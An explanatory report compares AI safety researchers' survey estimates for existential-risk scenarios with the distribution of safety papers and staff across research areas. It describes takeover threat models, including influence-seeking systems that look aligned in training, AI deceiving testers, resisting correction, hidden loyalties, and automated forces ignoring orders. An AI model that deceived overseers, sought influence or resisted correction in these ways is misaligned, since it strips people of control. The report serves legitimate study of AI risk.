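# AI safety researchers' scenario probabilities compared with where their research effort goes

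## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI safety is research aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers have described several ways AI could lead to such a catastrophe. They call each account of a cause and the main steps that follow from it a scenario or threat model. In some scenarios, AI systems seize power against their developers' wishes. In others, people use AI to cause the harm, or humans lose influence over many years without anyone intending it.

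Researchers do not agree on which scenario is most likely. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 how likely five scenarios were, and the median probabilities were all between 10% and 12.5%. Published research looks much less evenly divided. Multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when many AI systems interact, makes up about 2% of the AI safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by AI have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI, in both technical research and governance.

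These figures do not yet show a mismatch. Research topics are different from scenarios, and a paper on one topic may help with several scenarios. Effort here means research labour, and measuring it by papers, money or full-time-equivalent staff may give different results. The comparison also depends on how the scenarios are defined, because some have no clear boundary between them.

### The scenarios

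In their survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett labelled the fast version of AI takeover "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. For example, a company could train a system to maximise production, and the system could overtake human experts at every intellectual task, including AI research, before any government or rival could respond. It would then take control of land, energy and factories to produce more. The system may understand what people wanted and still pursue something else, because training gave it a different goal. Bostrom's book contains many other scenarios, and Carlier, Clarke and Schuett came to think the label was probably a mistake.

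In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) doubted that failure would look like this unless AI progress was very fast, and described two slower routes. Part 1 starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than reducing actual crime. A police force that relies on AI systems, and judges them by complaints and by how safe citizens say they feel, may do well at first. Later, the easiest way to improve the figures is to hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate the public. The same happens in companies and legislatures. People correct the measures until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and themselves depend on AI systems with some measurable target. Many people get richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that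 things have gone wrong.

Part 2 concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends will perform well because doing so gains it more influence. Its scores look the same as those of a system with the intended goal. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies systems gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to exploit the process. The catastrophe comes once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems stop behaving as intended, and the disruption causes others to fail. It could also happen without visible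 destruction, if military leaders issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and discover that the emergency response has the same fault.

An AI-exacerbated war is a war between humans that developments in AI cause or worsen, and that ends in catastrophe. For example, even if every AI system obeys its operators, AI could let one nuclear power track the submarines its rival relies on for retaliation. The rival might then strike first because it fears its deterrent is about to become worthless.

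Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war. The AI system contributes to the harm by doing what its users ask. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design and produce a new pathogen and then releases it.

Gradual disempowerment is one of two further scenarios that have become prominent since the 2020 survey. Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how economies, states and cultures that no longer depend on people could stop serving them. People now influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, governments need productive taxpayers, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI does most of the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to do what its citizens want, much as some oil-rich states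 can neglect theirs. Redistribution may not solve this, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state and have lost their economic hold over it. The process does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

The other addition is AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power over everyone else. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that need. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen. Military AI systems might obey a head of state instead of the law, or an attacker might hack them. A company executive could also train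 AI systems with a hidden loyalty, which those systems could pass on to later generations of AI that the armed forces then adopt. Even a small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out coups by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

### Where the scenarios overlap

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems take control from humans in pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In a gradual loss of control, humans lose influence as AI takes over decisions and work, without a sudden seizure of power. The scenarios fall under these two headings and the human-caused ones roughly as follows.

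| Scenario | Main cause | Misaligned takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with unintended goals | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Many AI systems that seek influence | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems that pursue measurable substitutes for what people want | Disputed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competitive pressure to replace people with AI | No: gradual loss of control |
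| AI-exacerbated war | Humans at war | No |
| Misuse | People who intend the harm | No |
| AI-enabled human takeover | A person or small group seeking power | No, though the methods are similar |

The dispute over part 1 is about what would make the loss of control permanent. Those who count it as takeover point out that dependence on a flawed system is not enough to make the flaw permanent. YouTube, for example, once trained its recommendation algorithm to maximise clicks but later changed it. A flaw can last forever only if something blocks its repair, and they think the only plausible obstacle is AI systems that resist correction, which amounts to seeking power. *What failure looks like* gives them some support, since Christiano expected millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals to eventually oppose large-scale repairs.

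The same essay also supports the gradual reading. Christiano compared the forces that take control from humans, at least in the short term, to corporate lobbying against the public interest. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily, so competition can also block the repair. Deception doesn't require a long-range plan for power either, because developers who train a system on human approval already reward it for answers that fool people. Neither reading is clearly wrong, and the choice between them affects any comparison with research effort, because part 1 accounts for about a third of the probability that the survey's respondents put on its three AI takeover scenarios. The comparison should therefore include calculations for both readings.

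Part 1 of Christiano's essay also resembles gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay as related work. In part 1 the AI systems have the wrong goals, whereas in gradual disempowerment every system could follow its instructions faithfully while the institutions around it drift away from human interests.

The boundaries between other scenarios are also unclear. Christiano thought a conflict between states was a likely trigger for the cascade of failures in part 2, so a catastrophe of that kind might look like a war. The survey's options had exclusions to keep them apart. For example, misuse in a war that AI brought about counted as war. The researchers who ran the survey acknowledged afterwards that the options were still not fully separate. They also defined an AI catastrophe broadly, to include any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing,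 deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in a world that had never built advanced AI would count if a well-behaved AI system would have prevented it. The researchers intended this but conceded that they should have made it clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. AI-enabled human takeover had no option of its own, so a respondent who feared it would have had to choose between misuse and "other scenarios".

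In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both be examples. Ngo argues that the actors and their position matter more than the usual labels suggest. For example, a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. This may be a better way to think about defence, but it makes the existing surveys harder to use, since their respondents had to put humans and AI systems in separate categories.

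### Conditional and overall probability

The survey's percentages are conditional probabilities. The question was not how likely an AI catastrophe is. Respondents had to suppose that one had happened and say which scenario was the cause. For scenarios that do not overlap, the relation is

P(scenario was the cause, given a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through that scenario) ÷ P(any AI catastrophe).

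Suppose a researcher puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, made up of 5 percentage points for misaligned takeover, 3 for misuse and 2 for war. The probabilities of these scenarios, conditional on a catastrophe, are 50%, 30% and 20%. A colleague who puts the overall chance at 50%, split into 25, 15 and 10 points, has the same conditional probabilities but thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely. Conditional probabilities can therefore inform how to divide effort among scenarios, but they cannot determine how much effort AI safety deserves in total.

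A change in one scenario's risk also changes the conditional probabilities of the others. If new safety work halved the first researcher's takeover risk from 5 points to 2.5, the total would fall to 7.5 and the conditional probability of misuse would rise from 30% to 40%, even though misuse had become no more likely. It therefore matters whether respondents were estimating residual risk, the risk that remains after the work already done and the work they expect. A researcher might give takeover a low probability because they find the scenario implausible, or because they expect many capable people to prevent it.

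The literature also includes overall probabilities for single scenarios, which are easy to confuse with conditional ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. This is an overall probability, in addition to Critch's estimate for other AI risks. Since the total for all AI risks cannot exceed 100%, the corresponding conditional probability is at least 50%, and higher if the total is below 100%.

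### Why effort need not match probability

Even perfect agreement on the probabilities would not determine how research should be divided. People trying to do the most good commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the scale of the harm, which here includes its probability. Tractability is how much a unit of extra effort reduces the risk. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. It matters mainly because early researchers tend to take the easiest gains, so the thousandth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the tenth.

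Suppose that misaligned takeover accounts for 40% of the total risk and has 1,000 researchers, while another scenario accounts for 10% and has 20. If one more researcher could remove either a ten-thousandth of the takeover risk or a thousandth of the other, working on takeover would reduce the total risk by 0.004%, and working on the less likely scenario would reduce it by 0.01%, two and a half times as much. But perhaps nobody has found a useful way to work on the less likely scenario, and the extra researcher would remove only one part in 20,000 of its risk. That would reduce the total by 0.0005%, an eighth of what the same person could achieve on takeover, and the uneven division of researchers would look sensible.

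80,000 Hours applied the test to extreme power concentration, which includes AI-enabled human takeover, using the terms scale, neglectedness and solvability. It thought the scale could be very large and knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on the AI-driven form of the risk. Solvability was hard to judge because so few people had tried anything. Almost everyone has an interest in prevention, including most powerful people, who might lose out to a rival, but someone already on the way to absolute power could remove the safeguards. 80,000 Hours ranked the problem among the most pressing in the world but advised most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. People can therefore rank a problem highly and accept that few work on it without being confused.

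Four explanations might account for a gap between the probabilities and the effort. The tractability explanation is that researchers concentrate on some scenarios because extra work there reduces risk more. The leverage explanation is that work aimed at misaligned takeover also reduces the risk from other scenarios, so counting work by its stated target understates the effort that benefits those scenarios. The path-dependence explanation is that the current division of effort persists because of how the field began and grew, whatever its merits now. The inconsistency explanation is that researchers do not act on their own estimates.

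## How likely safety researchers think each scenario is

Only one published survey appears to have asked a sizeable group of safety researchers to divide the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe among scenarios. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett invited 135 people in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. Most of those invited worked at non-profit or academic groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, or at the funder Open Philanthropy. The invitations did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, so the survey missed safety staff at the companies building the most advanced systems.

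### The 2020 results

All the scenario probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

| Option | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" (fast takeover by one system) | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (many influence-seeking systems) | 10–12.5% | 16% |
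| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (measurable substitute goals) | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The published summary gives only the ranges. The separate means for the first three scenarios come from a full paper that circulated privately. With 75 respondents and such widely spread answers, chance alone could move each mean by two or three points, so the difference between 16% and 18% is not meaningful.

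Respondents gave the three AI takeover scenarios about half of the probability in total (median 50%, mean 49%). Counting part 1 as gradual loss of control puts that category at 18% and leaves about 32% for misaligned takeover. The combined figure for war and misuse is less certain. Each had a mean of at least 15%, so together they should be at least 30%, but subtracting everything else from 100% leaves only 26%. The means add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because respondents skipped some scenarios.

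"Other scenarios" had the highest median of any option. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, later described versions of the non-takeover scenarios in an overview of AI misuse. A few of the scenarios respondents described were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so takeover's real share was probably somewhat above half.

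The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. They may still have found a sudden jump in AI capabilities as plausible as before. Only one scenario can be the first to destroy humanity's potential, so a researcher who comes to expect a war or a slower takeover to happen earlier will lower their estimate for "Superintelligence" even if their view of such a jump hasn't changed. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the results came out.

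Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post based on the full paper, gives the fullest public account of respondents' overall estimates. The median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 10%, and at about 5% within 50 years. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median rose to about 25% if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism, the movements behind much of the field, did no further work on AI safety and governance.

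The gap between 10% and 25% suggests that respondents expected this work to prevent more than half of the risk. The scenario question assumed that the work continues, so the percentages in the table should describe the risk that remains despite it. Each scenario's share of the risk could be very different without the work. For example, if takeover accounts for 5 of the remaining 10 points and the work prevents only takeover, then takeover would account for 20 of the 25 points, or 80%, without the work. If the work instead reduces every scenario in the same proportion, takeover's share would be 50% either way. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett do not appear to have asked respondents to divide the 25% among the scenarios, so we cannot tell from the survey which case is closer to the respondents' view.

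Respondents also tended slightly to worry most about scenarios close to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten's reading of the paper's graphs, people in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The differences were roughly 10% to 15%. Either people choose work that fits their beliefs or their work shapes their beliefs, and a single survey can't show which.

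### Individual and average beliefs

Individual researchers may not have thought the scenarios equally likely, although the averages are similar. If four researchers each considered a different scenario much more likely than the rest, their answers could still average out evenly.

| | Fast takeover | Slow takeover | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
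| Researcher C | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Researcher D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Mean | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The mean for each scenario is 25%, as it would be if all four researchers had answered 25% throughout, though none of them holds that view. The medians are lower and add up to only 40%. Adding medians can also give a badly wrong total for a group of scenarios. The four researchers' totals for the two takeover scenarios are 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%, with a median of 50%, but the medians for the two scenarios add up to 20%.

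Both effects appear in the real survey. Every mean is higher than the corresponding median because a minority of respondents gave large answers. The medians of the three takeover scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, well below the 50% that the median respondent gave the three combined. Adding up the medians would therefore wrongly suggest that safety researchers no longer thought takeover was the main danger.

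Individual answers were opinionated. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario and 51% to at least two. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points depending on the option. For "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%, so a quarter of respondents thought this scenario at least four times as likely as another quarter did.

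The respondents were less divided than the four imaginary researchers, however. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett found that answers were, on average, 9 to 18 points from the mean. The average distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

The correlations between scenarios were weak. A respondent who gave a high probability to one takeover scenario was not much more likely to give a high probability to another, so respondents did not divide neatly into a takeover camp and a misuse camp. The correlations might have been stronger if people had also answered for scenarios they had barely considered.

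Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise, and the same people might have given noticeably different answers a month later.

The average is a reasonable estimate of the risks themselves, because individual errors partly cancel out, though they cancel less if everyone has read the same few essays. It is a poor guide to whether researchers act on their beliefs. If A, B, C and D each worked on the scenario they thought most likely, their effort would be evenly divided. If all four worked on fast takeover, three of them would need some reason other than probability. But a field made up entirely of people like A, who thinks fast takeover most likely, could consistently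 work on fast takeover alone. Telling these cases apart would require matching each person's estimates with that person's work. Outsiders cannot do this with the survey, because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers.

### Weaknesses of the survey

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and advised readers to treat it as one piece of evidence among many. They noticed early that the scenarios overlapped but failed to solve the problem. They tested the questions on about ten people, one at a time, and more than once a tester asked them to undo a change the previous tester had suggested. One thing the testers disagreed about was whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive.

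Some concepts were also vague, so two respondents could interpret "existential catastrophe" or "caused by" differently and answer different questions without the researchers knowing. The three researchers later concluded that they should have relied less on precise probability questions and asked more open ones, or perhaps conducted interviews. They also had not registered their hypotheses or methods in advance, which makes patterns they noticed in the data less reliable than patterns they had set out to test.

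The broad definition of an AI catastrophe probably affected the "other scenarios" option more than the rest. The definition included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI system would have prevented, but the "war" option required that developments in AI had made the catastrophe possible. Respondents who took the definition literally would have had to put such a war under "other scenarios". Part of the 20% to 25% for that option may therefore reflect catastrophes that AI would have prevented rather than ones it contributed to, although the researchers guessed that most respondents did not think of this.

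The list of options may also have shaped the answers. People dividing probability among the items on a list tend to give each item a similar amount, however the list is drawn up. An even division among six options would give each about 17%, and the means for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. Takeover had three options and misuse only one, so a survey with three kinds of misuse and one takeover option might well have produced a lower figure for takeover. This can't be the whole explanation, since most individuals did not divide their probability evenly, but it is a reason to treat the 50% for takeover as rough.

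One reader of the survey tried to derive research priorities from its percentages. The reader assigned each scenario to a field of work and calculated that research on cooperation was about half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems. One of the survey's authors replied that scenarios and fields don't match one to one, since some improvements in cooperation, for example, would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader accepted that a more precise model would help but thought rough comparisons took little enough effort to be worth making. Both points are fair, and the lack of a one-to-one match also complicates any comparison of the survey's percentages with counts of papers or staff.

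### What later surveys and interviews add

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a similar population, sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and receiving 44 replies. Respondents gave a median probability of 20%, and a mean of about 30%, that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. For the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

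These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey. Bensinger's second question covered only unintended AI behaviour, yet the median answer was three times the 2020 respondents' overall estimate of 10%, which also included misuse and war. One reason is that the two surveys reached different people. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. The MIRI staff's median answer to Bensinger's second question was 70%. But even without MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer, the median is 26%.

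The format may explain some of the rest. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had respondents choose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number. Wording also mattered, as one of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the second question but said that a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%. The 50% included worlds in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.

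Bensinger's survey is evidence that many safety researchers took misalignment very seriously and that they disagreed widely, with answers at least as far apart as 2% and 96%. It does not break the risk down by scenario, and combining it with the 2020 survey cannot provide a breakdown, because dividing 30% by 10% would give an impossible conditional probability of misalignment of 300%.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), written for the research organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone and counted only the views that people expressed.

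One of the two sceptics, Alex Turner, argued that language models had proved good at understanding what people mean, whereas older arguments had assumed that AI systems would follow the literal words of a request and ignore its purpose. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but that it would probably happen because a human had asked for it. The other, Nora Belrose, put the chance of takeover at about 1% and was more worried about permanent extreme inequality, at about 5%. Belrose's reasoning resembles the argument for gradual disempowerment. Most people can now earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become, and AI that does everything better might remove that limit.

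Gillian Hadfield described a scenario that does not fit any of the named options in the 2020 survey. In her scenario, AI systems that cannot reliably follow social and legal rules become part of banking and law, people stop trusting those institutions, and the economy collapses in something like a general bank run. Four other interviewees thought events would be too complicated for any simple story. A respondent with that view would presumably have put a lot of probability on "other scenarios" in the survey.

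McLean chose the interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made takeover look less popular among researchers than it was. The interviews are also dated, since the last one took place almost three years ago.

The largest recent study covered harms much less extreme than existential catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

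The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 in two cases, one where governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks and one where they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The mean estimates for the categories closest to the scenarios are below.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
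| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The averages are again close together, and the uncertainty is larger than most of the differences between them. For example, the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%. The similar averages also hide differences of opinion. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

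Dividing each of these figures by their total would not give valid conditional probabilities, because the categories overlap too much. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and dangerous capabilities also includes harm from misaligned systems. There is no separate category for war. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur. They also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so different people produced the numbers in different rows.

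The threshold makes an even bigger difference. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic in this study but would not come close to ending humanity's potential. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Some of that gap arises because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. A lower threshold also tends to raise the probability of misuse relative to takeover, because misuse can plausibly kill a million people without threatening the species, whereas a successful AI takeover would probably be existential. The five-year horizon may have the same effect, because takeover requires more advanced systems than many kinds of attack do.

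The participants were experts on AI risk, broadly defined to include discrimination, privacy and environmental harm. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. When all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by power centralisation and disinformation. Misalignment was not among the top five. These results describe the wider community that works on AI risk, and only some of its members do the safety research that this report examines.

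The estimate for misalignment falls by nearly half from one column to the other, about the same proportion as weapons and cyberattacks, while the estimate for power centralisation falls by somewhat less. These falls are weak evidence of tractability, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any particular measure would work, and "pragmatic" could mean different policies to different experts. The risks that fell furthest in percentage points were also among those that started highest, so they had the most room to fall.

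Surveys of AI researchers in general are larger still, but most of the respondents do not work on AI safety, so these surveys cannot show whether safety researchers' work matches their own probability estimates. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and that existential risk was not their main concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers gives a median probability of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction.

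### What may have changed since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 question with safety researchers. Its results are more than six years old and predate most of what people now know about large language models. Respondents answered about two months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. The question had no separate options for gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled human takeover. Astral Codex Ten illustrated the misuse option with dictators and billionaires who use AI to entrench themselves forever, so the misuse figure may include some of the probability of human takeover.

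Some overall estimates have changed a lot. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks put the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023. But the higher total does not show which scenario he thought had become more likely. Public estimates also often combine scenarios. The same work quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a range of 10% to 25%, which covers both failures of the AI system itself and harm by people, organisations and states.

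More capable AI may raise every risk in similar proportion, which would leave the scenarios' relative likelihoods unchanged. Better hacking skills, for instance, would help both a criminal group and a misaligned AI system. One expert in the Delphi study expected AI to be able to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours without help by 2030, and to carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. AI agents can already do many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such progress could make takeover, misuse and war more likely, and it also brings closer the economy without human workers that gradual disempowerment requires.

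Evidence of misbehaviour should affect estimates of how likely takeover is more directly. In 2019, Christiano left open how often training would produce systems that seek influence while appearing to behave well. Each clear case of an AI system deceiving its testers makes it harder to believe that training never produces such systems. In Saeri and colleagues' study, an expert described deceptive capabilities as "well demonstrated" and said that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls. Others replied that AI systems have no real goals, and that any harm would come from the human values they learn from their training data.

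The effect of such evidence on residual risk is less clear. Developers can study and correct the failures they catch, and alarming cases may persuade governments to act. If these responses work, visible misbehaviour could lower the chance of takeover. But if the corrections only teach systems to avoid detection, visible failures would fall while the danger remained. A researcher's estimate after 2025 would depend a lot on which outcome they expected.

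Views about speed may have shifted too. Most of the 2020 respondents had become less worried about sudden takeover by one system. But of the five people who discussed speed with McLean in 2023 and 2024, four thought AI progress was likely to become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. Five people are too few to establish a trend, but concern about sudden takeover may not have kept falling after 2020.

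Without a new survey, the best option is to calculate how changes in risk since 2020 would affect takeover's share of the scenarios' total probability. Suppose that share was half in 2020. If the risk of takeover has since doubled while the others stayed the same, its share is now 67%, and if the others doubled instead, it is 33%. If part 1 of *What failure looks like* is counted as gradual loss of control, takeover's 2020 share is 32%, and the same two changes would bring it to 48% or 19%.

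## Where the research effort goes and which scenarios it serves

Nobody appears to have counted AI safety research by scenario. Existing counts group papers by research area and staff by employer. To compare effort with the scenario probabilities, we therefore have to count the work in each area and then decide which scenarios that area serves. Both steps are rough, and the second affects the result more.

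### Conference papers

The largest count, from 2026, covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 research areas.

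| Research area | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model | 199 |
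| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as weapons design or hacking | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch a model's outputs or reasoning for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what happens when many AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Test whether models hide their aims | 34 |
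| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict AI progress and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 |
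| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 |

The first five areas account for four-fifths of the papers. The field has grown so fast that three-quarters of the papers date from 2025 and 2026, even with NeurIPS 2026 not yet counted, so the totals mostly describe recent research. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Sorting papers by title and abstract has weaknesses. An abstract often leaves out why the researchers did the work, and a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception can appear under only one of those topics. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as explaining a model's decisions to its users, is also unclear. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes disagreed.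 Some of the 2,328 papers may therefore have little to do with any catastrophe.

The conferences also miss a lot of safety research, because researchers publish much of it as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. A separate collection, compiled by following citations, contains nearly 4,000 safety papers written since 2020 but leaves out most blog posts.

These omissions affect some scenarios more than others. Policy researchers mostly write for governments and policy journals, so the 26 governance papers at machine-learning conferences are a poor measure of how much governance research exists. Biorisk researchers also have security reasons for keeping some results private. But the conferences also miss work on takeover. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual overview of the field, lists 22 recent papers and posts on control, a method designed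 for models that may be secretly working against their developers. The three conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years.

The papers and the 2020 survey also cover different people. Only about 600 of the safety papers have a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, and in 2026 the proportion was 150 out of 954. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links, so the true number is somewhat higher. Even so, academics outside the safety organisations wrote most of the safety papers, and many of them may never have considered how likely each scenario is. A mismatch between the papers and the survey would therefore not show that the survey's respondents ignore their own estimates.

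### Staff

Staff counts are a closer match to the group surveyed. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) at each. The totals are about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones (policy, governance, advocacy and related research), up from 300 and 100 in a similar exercise in 2022.

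The technical organisations still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs in total. The figures below show the total for each category.

| Category | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
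| Lock-in risk | 2 |
| Eight smaller categories | 36 |

Multi-agent alignment accounts for 1.8% of the technical staff and 1.9% of the conference papers. Of its 11 people, eight are in a research group around the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and three are at the company Softmax. Two people, both at Formation Research, work on lock-in risk, the danger that some group or set of values becomes impossible to dislodge.

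The agreement between the two counts is partly luck, because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, for example, although the company also has teams for alignment, control and safeguards against misuse. All 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluators. ACS, the research group of Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, appears under "interdisciplinary", so the category names don't show any work on gradual disempowerment.

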